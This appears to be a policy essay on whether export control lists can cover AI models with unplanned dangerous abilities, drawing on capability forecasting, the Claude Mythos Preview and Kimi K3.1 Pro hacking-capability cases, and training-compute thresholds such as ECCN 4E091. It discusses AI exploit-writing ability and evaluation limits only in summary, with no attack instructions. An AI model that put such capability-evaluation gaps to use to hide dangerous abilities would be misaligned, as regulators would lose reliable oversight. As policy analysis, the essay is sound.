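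Tests that give credit for partial progress warn of an emerging capability earlier than tests that count only full success. In July 2026 the British and American government AI testing institutes published results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such work, reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also lists how often each model passed each milestone toward a working attack on a piece of software.

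The table simplifies real attacks. The later steps in the simulated network needed longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model could improve steadily at the early steps and then stall. A model may also retry a failed step, which makes full success more likely than $p^{10}$.

### How well researchers forecast abilities now

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs to predict the result of a large one. Scaling laws predict loss well, and Wei and colleagues cite curves that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. But a regulator wants to know what a model can do, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially in their capabilities.

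Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it got worse, rose and fell, varied too noisily to forecast, showed no trend, or jumped. Small changes in method also affected the results. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in one research group's experiments but rose and fell in another's, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. Lourie and colleagues describe this as the state of current practice, which better techniques might improve.

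Two studies from 2026 have improved on it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a neural network to extend a model's accuracy curve so far. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard type of scaling law. But the method relies on past accuracy, so it has little information to use when a model has scored only zeros.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address exactly that problem. They make a benchmark easier by giving the model hints, such as the first part of a worked solution, so that even small models score above zero. They then fit one formula to all the results. In its simplest form it is

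$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, $C$ is the logarithm of training compute (or of the number of weights), $H$ is the amount of help, and the researchers fit the three $\beta$ values to the data. Since $C$ and $H$ are added together, more help has the same effect as a bigger model. The researchers can therefore measure small models with hints, fit the formula, and set $H$ to zero to predict how a much larger model will do without help. The version they use for forecasts also has a floor and a ceiling.

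On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, one family of models scored near zero until training compute reached $10^{22}$ FLOP. When researchers showed the models half the words of a worked solution, every model from $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Their best forecast used hints from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced each token. Using only models trained with up to $10^{20}$ FLOP, they predicted the 25.9% score of a model with a thousand times as much training compute to within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law based on the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

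Across the model families and benchmarks that van Adrichem and colleagues tried, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The standard method does much worse in their study than in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* because they concentrated on hard cases, where some models in a family score zero.

An error of 4.3 points is small enough for warning a regulator that a model family will soon gain a capability, but it is less satisfactory for setting a legal cut-off, since half of the forecasts missed by more than that. The benchmarks also covered only mathematics and academic questions. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect the method to work on long tasks in which a model acts by itself, such as hacking, but they have not yet shown that it does.

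The method also requires a benchmark, and usually a set of correct solutions, before anyone can make a forecast. Officials could therefore use it to anticipate an untargeted ability only if somebody has already thought to test for that ability.

Developers are better placed than governments to forecast capabilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple laws when researchers control how they train the models, and that forecasts are otherwise much noisier. A developer can hold its methods constant over a series of small runs, but an official who looks at finished models from ten companies has no control over how they were trained.

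### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. It found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also wrote an attack that gave someone without an account complete control of a machine running FreeBSD, another operating system. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) the next morning.

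Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, could do very little of this. Given flaws it had found in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. If, for illustration, each model made 400 attempts and an exploit took ten equally difficult steps, the success rate per step would have risen from about 59% to 92%. That is a large improvement, but much less startling than a 90-fold increase in exploits.

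A test with partial credit supports this reading. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program's execution. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the lowest two grades, at least twice as many as Opus 4.6. Most of the surprise was at grade 5, the level that matters to an attacker, where Mythos Preview took control of ten programs and Opus 4.6 took control of none.

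Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws. By this account the capabilities were not a training target, but the word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that the model learned about security from ordinary code and technical writing without anyone setting out to teach it.

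The ability was only partly unexpected. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which was correct but a poor guide to the next model. But Anthropic already tested regularly for exploits, so it knew what to look for. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, called the model a step up in a field "where cyber performance was already rapidly improving". Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, which suggests that the ability came from general progress in AI rather than something peculiar to Anthropic's training. An observer in 2025 could have predicted that models would get better at this, but would have had more trouble predicting when and by how much.

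The case provides less evidence about whether abilities appear abruptly as models get larger, because Anthropic compared two successive products that may differ in many ways besides size. Wei and colleagues compared families of models at many sizes.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available and first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) identify the jump in exploit-writing ability as one of the main reasons for the restriction in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

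In October Anthropic moved the participants into a wider programme that also covers later models and has three levels of access for security professionals. By then it had released Mythos 5, one of two Claude models named in a 2026 US export order.

Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview in this way because it had tested the model before release and kept the weights on its own servers. If the same ability had been discovered in an open-weight model only after release, the developer could not have restricted access to it, because the weights would already have been public.

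### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that discovers an unwanted ability could try to remove its source from the training data. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. It removed cyber-related data and kept general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot announced the model on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the full weights by 4 November. It said it did not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

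According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as Moonshot did more post-training, the later stage that turns a basic text predictor into a useful assistant. Moonshot traced the rise to security content in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. It removed both.

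Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
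| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

K3.1 Pro gained 48 points over K3 with the removal and would have gained 57 without it, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot kept its model below the best rival open-weight model on this test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, but did not make it weak at hacking.

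The scoring rule makes the removal look somewhat less effective than it was, because allowing three attempts at each task pushes all high scores towards 100%. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, success on a single attempt would be about 13% for K3, 54% for K3.1 Pro without the removal and 43% for the released model. By that measure, the removal cancelled more than a quarter of the gain. Neither assumption is realistic, but the calculation shows that the size of the effect depends on the scoring rule, as it did in the dispute over emergence.

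The experiment is unusually informative because developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without a particular kind of training data. It shows that a model keeps most of the ability even when its developer leaves out security material late in training. This fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, in which hacking skill follows from skill at coding and reasoning.

The experiment does not show that ordinary code is enough to teach a model to hack. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. Moonshot's filters may also have missed some security material. A cleaner experiment would exclude security content throughout training, but that would be very expensive for a model of nearly three trillion weights.

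K3.1 Pro is also a less clear case of an untargeted ability than Mythos Preview. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained it to hack, but Moonshot had included security tasks in reinforcement learning until the company decided to remove them. Those tasks may have been meant for defenders, but they teach largely the same skill that hacking requires.

The distinction could soon matter in Chinese law. ChinaTechNews reports that, a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of AI tools for finding flaws in software. Moonshot designed K3.1 Pro as a general assistant and tried to make it worse at hacking, yet the released model can write working exploits for four out of five flaws in Moonshot's test.

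## The argument that a list cannot name an unplanned capability

Suppose an official had to write a control list entry that covered Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, because of its hacking ability, but left out ordinary assistants. Moonshot built the model as an ordinary assistant, so its design gives the official little to go on. The general argument against listing AI models runs roughly as follows:

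1. A list entry must describe its item in advance.
2. Somebody must be able to check the description on the item when it changes hands.
3. A model's dangerous abilities are not part of its design specification.
4. Those abilities can change after the transfer, through fine-tuning (extra training on new examples), added tools or better prompting.

Therefore a list of specifications will miss hazardous models, catch harmless ones, or both.

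Doubts about whether governments can define what they control predate general-purpose AI. Evans (2009), in the doctoral thesis *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identified three assumptions behind international export controls: that governments know whom to target, can control the movement of technology between countries, and can define the items to be controlled.

The premises about AI draw most heavily on *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They describe an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities can appear in a model during development or after release without anyone predicting or noticing them. This happens partly because a general-purpose model can attempt far more tasks than anybody could test, and partly because users keep finding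 abilities the developer missed. Anderljung and colleagues were writing mainly about safety rules for developers, and they remained optimistic that regulators could find a workable definition.

### Describing the item in advance

Official export control criteria support the demand for a description. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018) include the criteria members use to choose dual-use items. Members consider whether they can write "a clear and objective specification of the item", whether they can control its export effectively, and whether buyers can get it elsewhere.

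A defender of lists can answer that no technical parameter has ever described the danger itself. The missile entry specifies a payload and a range, not the harm a missile could do to a city. On this view, an AI entry need not name hacking or any other capability, as long as it names some property that dangerous models have and most harmless ones lack. This is a good answer, and it means that the argument against lists cannot rest on their failure to name a capability. The harder question is whether the property will remain a reliable proxy for danger. Physics connects a rocket's propellant to its range, and the connection will be the same in 20 years. But any link between a model's measurable properties and its hacking ability is a statistical pattern among the models built so far, and new training methods can change it.

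Defenders also point out that governments can revise lists. Wassenaar's members agreed another set of changes at their 2025 plenary, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*. To make revision much faster, Gupta and Reddie propose that NIST's AI centre run a standing set of tests on dangerous tasks. If these showed that, say, a cluster of mid-range chips was enough to automate the search for software flaws, that would trigger an immediate update to the Commerce Department's thresholds.

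Revising a control list works better for machines than for downloadable files. A government that lists a machine tool two years late still controls every later sale, but if it lists an open-weight model two years late, it controls none of the copies people have already downloaded. Even restricted sharing can fail quickly. When Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount. A late entry can still help with a closed-weight model, because the developer controls access.

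Anderljung and colleagues consider a list of dangerous capabilities, rather than specifications, that an expert regulator would write and revise as the technology changes. They worry that it could still be too rigid to keep up with AI, or that regulators would gradually widen it until it burdened harmless work. It would also leave developers unsure whether a model they were planning would fall under the rules.

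### Checking the description at the transfer

Exporters do most of the checking against control lists themselves. The Wassenaar Arrangement recommends that a firm's technical staff help classify the items it designs, and that a reseller ask the original supplier for specifications. This works when the people who built an item know the property that determines its classification. An AI developer knows how many weights its model has and how long it trained, but must run tests to learn whether the model can break into a network.

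A model is easier to inspect than a missile in one respect, because an evaluator can run identical copies of a model thousands of times, while a missile test destroys the missile. So the claim that nobody can check a model's abilities is too strong.

The tests are much better at proving an ability than at ruling one out. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack once in 100 independent attempts, on average. It will fail 100 attempts in a row about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), and the evaluator may then report that it cannot carry out the attack. Someone with a copy of the weights who makes 1,000 attempts can expect about ten successes, and can usually tell which hacking attempts worked.

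The inspectors would also need new skills. CFG doubts that existing dual-use regulators have the expertise to detect abilities that apply across several fields, such as skill at scientific research that would help develop both chemical and biological weapons. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the United States has no trusted, standardised process for evaluating the security risks of the most capable models, and so relies on blunt tools such as emergency export controls. Money and staff could narrow this gap, but not the asymmetry in the tests.

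### Deciding what the item is

When a rocket is exported, the item to inspect is plainly the rocket, but with an AI model it could be the weights, access to a running copy, or each answer the model gives. A foreign user who asks a model for help through a website never receives the weights, so controlling only the export of weights would not stop the answer.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that US law already applies to some AI model outputs. The State Department's rules control technical data, meaning information needed to design, develop, produce or operate a listed weapon. The Commerce Department has a similar rule for dual-use technology. Both rules apply whether a person or a machine produced the information.

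The Law Reform Institute tested this with an expert who used to classify items for the State Department. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers plain questions, without tricks to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of the US Munitions List. The test was only a proof of concept, because nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right.

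American export law exempts information that is already public, but Just Security gives several reasons why this exemption will not always cover a model's answers. A model can combine scattered public facts into something that nobody has published. Under the weapons rules, information counts as public only if it is published through certain channels, such as libraries and bookshops. And an answer to one user is not a publication, even if anybody could have asked the same question.

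For closed-weight models, Just Security concludes that the exporter is most plausibly the company that built the model and gave the user access. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if it never intended the model to have the ability and a user tricked the model into answering. The company can hardly check each answer, because an expert may need hours to classify one piece of technical information. The rules also depend on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia.

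This part of the law helps defenders of lists, because an entry for missile guidance data applies to a model's answer about missile guidance even though no official foresaw that a model could give one. A list can therefore cover an unplanned ability whose danger resembles a known weapon, even if the list doesn't mention AI.

Export control lists cover hacking less well. Under Wassenaar's intrusion software entries, a model's written explanation of how to build an attack may need a licence while the working attack code does not.

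### Abilities that no design document contains

According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the 2013 intrusion software controls are the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software. They are a discouraging precedent for controlling unplanned capabilities, because they cover tools "specially designed" or modified for the purpose. Carlini and colleagues report that nobody explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to write exploits.

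But a list can cover a capability that no designer intended. The missile entry covers a satellite launcher even if its engineers never thought of weapons, because anyone with the drawings can calculate its range. The argument therefore needs the premise that nobody can calculate a model's dangerous abilities from its design. That is true today, although forecasts based on smaller models are improving.

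The best objection is that overall capability is predictable even when individual skills are not. AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. As the models improved, it had to replace its tests with harder ones, moving from chat questions to hacking puzzles and then to simulated multi-step attacks.

Individual skills improve less regularly than the average. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* collected about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Attackers also need to find flaws, which is a separate skill, so a jump in either can matter more than the average suggests.

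Anderljung and colleagues also distinguish smooth overall performance from sudden changes in particular abilities. They respond to the claim that the sudden changes are a "mirage" produced by the scoring. They write that a smoother score might predict the ability that matters, but researchers often do not know beforehand which one to use. If a model gets a sum wrong, for example, a researcher could measure how far the answer is from the right number or how many steps the model got wrong, and the two measures could give different forecasts.

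If models' aggregate ability is predictable, that would support a list entry covering every model above some general level of ability. Such an entry would be less likely to miss the next Mythos Preview, but it would also cover models whose only unusual strength is in translation or mathematics. A licensing officer also could not use it to identify the dangers of a particular model. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how many models the entry covers and how burdensome the licence is.

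Another option is to restrict how a model is trained instead of what it can do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives the example of an agreement that limits computer code to 5% of a model's training data. Officials can write that rule in advance, and it would probably weaken hacking ability along with the AI research skills it is meant to limit. But it would also weaken legitimate coding assistants, and an inspector could not easily determine the percentage from the finished weights. The paper's example also caps the final model's test scores.

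### Changes after the transfer

A buyer can improve a model cheaply. In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model, while the most advanced models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars to create. Other methods that Anderljung and colleagues list, such as giving the model a search engine or having a second model look for better prompts, leave the weights unchanged, so an inspector could not detect them by comparing the weights before and after.

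Goods can change after export too, and list-writers have accounted for this. The missile entry takes into account how far a rocket could fly with a lighter warhead than the one advertised. Gupta and Reddie suggest a similar approach for AI. Their definition of a weaponised system includes one that could do serious harm after "low-resource modifications", but excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining before it could find military targets.

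The missile calculation has a natural limit, however, because a rocket with a given tank and engine has a maximum range. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for a model. Evaluators can try every known way to improve it, but not methods that people have yet to invent. A rule could add a safety margin, but its size would be a guess.

The premise also depends on control ending at the transfer. That is true of open-weight models, but the developer of a closed-weight model can watch how customers use it and withdraw access. Policy on AI chips has also been moving toward control after shipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access to advanced computing. So changes after transfer are a strong argument against relying on a list for open-weight models and a fairly weak one for closed-weight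 models, unless somebody steals the weights.

### Controls beyond the list

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that a list will contain mistakes, as every control list does. The regimes have never relied on lists alone. In 2003 the Wassenaar Arrangement's members agreed to require authorisation for unlisted dual-use items in some cases, and the Chemical Weapons Convention covers unlisted poisons through its general purpose criterion. A defender of lists can reasonably say that a list needs to cover only the clearest cases and that catch-all controls can deal with the rest.

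The Wassenaar agreement on unlisted items is narrow, though. It applies to destinations under an arms embargo, when the authorities tell the exporter that the item may have a military end use. The suggested definition of military end use is use with an item on a country's munitions list. A criminal's use of a model to attack a hospital would not meet that definition. Catch-all controls also depend on knowledge of the buyer, and a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download usually knows nothing about most of the people who do.

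### What critics and defenders conclude

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the most direct attack on the nuclear analogy, and its argument would apply even if every AI ability were planned. It argues that AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology and no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium. It adds that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees. If so, there is no obvious place for a cut-off. Missile range also rises by degrees, but the weight of an early warhead gave governments a reason to choose 500 kg. The article concludes that export controls can only buy time, and prefers standards bodies like those for aviation and medicines. It predates Mythos Preview, and its statement that AI is "not a weapon at all" is less reassuring about a model that can write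 working exploits overnight.

Shaw, Herzog and Potter, who come from the nonproliferation field, write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI "fits poorly" with a tradition of limiting capabilities that states can define and monitor. They write that the threat depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and which decisions people let it shape. They want restraint before release, which they call anticipatory arms control. In April 2026 their institute brought together more than 100 experts from AI companies, governments and universities, and then published seven principles, including that AI developers must help anticipate risks.

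That view suits nuclear weapons, which are Shaw and colleagues' main concern along with biology, because a bomb-maker still needs fissile material. It suits hacking less well. Mythos Preview wrote far more working exploits than its predecessor for the same browser flaws, so the model made most of the difference. The seven principles are also too general for an exporter to check a product against. But Shaw and colleagues do not reject thresholds, and say it is already time to develop shared ones for nuclear and biological risks.

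Many defenders of export controls are defending controls on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the American chip controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of a de facto nonproliferation regime and a foundation for wider agreements. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, urged Congress to "hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes". A chip's speed is part of its design, so these defenders can accept everything above about models.

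Others want to adapt controls on the models themselves. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) argues that rules based only on named companies and countries lag behind the market, because a restricted firm can buy access through a foreign subsidiary. It explicitly declines to argue for abandoning controls and recommends checks on resellers, owners and investors. These checks would help governments know whom to control, which is the first assumption on Evans's list, but not which models are dangerous enough to control.

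The United States tried one answer to that question in 2025, when it added an entry for models above $10^{26}$ operations. It later rescinded the entry, but *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that the legal authority behind it remains, so officials could write another.

### What a substitute parameter would have to do

A better parameter would still have to pass the four tests that successful entries pass, and AI makes each of them harder:

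- **Advance definition:** A developer should be able to tell from its plans whether a model will be covered. Anderljung and colleagues want this because their rules would apply to development as well as release.
- **Measurement:** An outsider should be able to confirm the value without relying on the developer's account of what the model is for. The rule must also say whether it applies to weights, access or answers.
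- **Tracking:** The value should rise with the danger across different developers and training methods, including dangers that nobody has thought to test for.
- **Robustness:** The cut-off should allow for cheap improvements after release, and a developer should not be able to lower the value while leaving the dangerous ability in place.

The first and third of these are in tension. What a developer knows before training, such as the data and the computing budget, is only loosely related to what the model will be able to do. Test results are much more closely related to the danger, but nobody has them until the model exists.

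As a compromise, Anderljung and colleagues suggest regulating only models likely to be more capable than the best model already shown to be safe. Regulators could then raise the threshold whenever a stronger model passed its tests. They would still have to judge from a training plan whether the next model will be stronger, and a model trained with less computing power may outperform one trained with more because it has better data or a more efficient algorithm.

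## Training compute as the controlled parameter

Lawmakers have used training compute more than any other measurable property to decide which AI models to regulate. The European Union, California and New York use it to identify models whose developers have extra duties. The US Commerce Control List also had an entry based on training compute for 22 months, but the government never enforced it.

### Counting the operations

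For each token of training data, the training program makes a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about four, because the program has to trace the error back both to the weights and to the signals that passed through them. Each weight therefore costs about six operations per token:

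$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The technical notes to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, derive the same formula for a model with a single layer.

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

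$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is nearly four times the EU's line of $10^{25}$ and a little over a third of the American line of $10^{26}$.

Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, and for these, $N$ in the formula counts only the weights in use. A model with a trillion weights that uses a tenth of them for each token takes about as much compute per training token as a model that uses all of its 100 billion weights.

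A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which would perform $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 20,000 of these chips would need about six months to reach $10^{26}$ operations. In practice they would need longer, because chips seldom run at their peak speed during training.

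There is less agreement about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, and exclude fine-tuning and other later stages. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model), and that recounting would be a heavy burden because many firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Developers have also put much more computation into reinforcement learning since 2024, so the 1% figure is out of date for many leading models. BIS counted all later training, and a recital in the EU's AI Act suggests doing the same and adding the computation used to generate synthetic data.

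Heim and Koessler note that no standard method of measurement exists, but they don't think the details matter much when the compute of the largest runs is growing about fourfold a year. They are right if the goal is to spot the largest models. But the details matter to an exporter whose model comes out at $9 \times 10^{25}$ by one method and $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ by another, because the choice of method determines whether the model exceeds $10^{26}$.

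### The case for compute

Advance definition is the hardest test to meet for AI models, and training compute meets it very well. A developer can estimate training compute from the planned model size and amount of data. Developers already do this carefully, since a large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost many millions of dollars. A regulator can therefore require precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, before training starts.

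Training compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and its meaning doesn't change when models outgrow a benchmark. Outsiders can also partly check it. A cloud company that rents out chips knows roughly how much computation a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or code, so Heim and Koessler suggest that such companies could help verify what developers report.

Customs officers could not work out training compute by inspecting an exported file of model weights the way they would inspect a rocket. Counting the weights gives $N$, but the file doesn't record how many tokens the developer trained them on. Officers would need records from the developer or the data centre, and if the developer owns its data centres, there is no outside cloud company to confirm the figure.

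Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is robust to evasion because a developer who cuts training compute while keeping the same methods will get a weaker, less dangerous model. By contrast, a developer might lower a model's benchmark score without making it much less capable. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler class this as gradual technical progress rather than evasion. That distinction is fair to developers but doesn't help a regulator much, because the more efficient model falls below the threshold either way.

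Training cost also rises with compute, so a compute threshold keeps small firms and universities out of the rule's scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip time costs about $7 million for a run of $10^{25}$ operations and $70 million for one of $10^{26}$, under an assumption about rental prices that they call optimistic. The computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips had been doubling about every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers less wealthy developers.

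The weakest part of the case for controlling training compute is the claim that compute tracks risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. None of these links is exact, and the errors accumulate. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

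They therefore want regulators to use training compute only as a first filter. Developers would have to report any model above the threshold to the government, and an evaluation of the model would determine which safeguards the developer needs. Regulators could require some precautions from the start, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. Other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and does a full risk assessment only if it does. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create.

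As a general principle, the cruder a metric is, the lighter and more provisional the requirement based on it should be. An export licence requirement is not light, particularly if the government expects to refuse most applications.

### ECCN 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule was the clearest attempt so far to put general-purpose models on a control list. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Much of it concerned chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of any AI model trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations. The E in 4E091 stands for technology, so BIS classed weights with blueprints and know-how rather than with software.

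BIS controlled the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish a model's architecture, and rivals can reverse-engineer it, but producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training. Someone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily. Anyone can copy the file, so a single theft is enough for the weights to spread.

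The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its use of training compute by calling it a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that, for a given architecture, performance rises with compute, and noted that developers fix a compute budget at the start of training. It also said it would consider better measures if any became available. BIS made this argument about performance in general and did not argue that compute tracked skill at hacking or weapons design.

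BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. First, models trained with less were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Second, government experts agreed that the next generation of models, trained with about $10^{26}$ operations, would make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security. The first reason, like the one behind the computer speed limits of the 1990s, would have justified the same threshold even if models above it had been harmless.

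The licence requirement applied worldwide. BIS would presume that it should deny applications, except those for exports to 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of those places could receive weights without an individual licence in most of the world if they met security conditions. This exception did not cover their offices in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

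BIS also claimed authority over closed weights that foreign firms trained abroad on advanced chips covered by US rules. It warned American cloud companies to ask questions if a foreign firm's US subsidiary wanted to train a model above the compute threshold, because the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent.

The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it. BIS presented continued access as an advantage, because foreign customers could benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in secure places. But the entry did not cover a controlled model's answers to foreign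 users.

### Rules for synthetic data

A developer can make a strong model with little training compute by training it on the outputs of a larger one, so BIS wrote a counting rule for such cases. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

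Suppose a developer trains a new model with $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations and uses 15% of them to train on unpublished text from a closed model that took $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. The new model's total is then at least $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, which puts it on the list. If the share were 9%, the total would stay at $4 \times 10^{25}$ and the model would not need a licence.

This was meant to make the parameter harder to evade, but it would have been difficult to apply. A firm that trained on a rival's outputs would have had to know the rival's training compute, which developers of closed-weight models often keep secret.

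### Open weights and the moving line

Entry 4E091 did not cover open weights, in line with the usual exemption for published material, but BIS also defended the exemption on its merits. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and it judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It thought that the benefits of open models to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks for now, and it promised to keep monitoring the situation.

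The exemption also covered models that somebody had built by training an open-weight model further, up to a limit. According to the entry, the extra training could use $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations or a quarter of a second, movable figure, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gave the first number as $2 \times 10^{25}$, evidently a drafting error.)

That movable figure came from a note which raised the line for closed models as open ones improved. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. The note therefore excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model, using the most efficient published methods. If $C_{\text{open}}$ is that number of operations, the effective line was

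$$T = \max(10^{26},\ C_{\text{open}})$$

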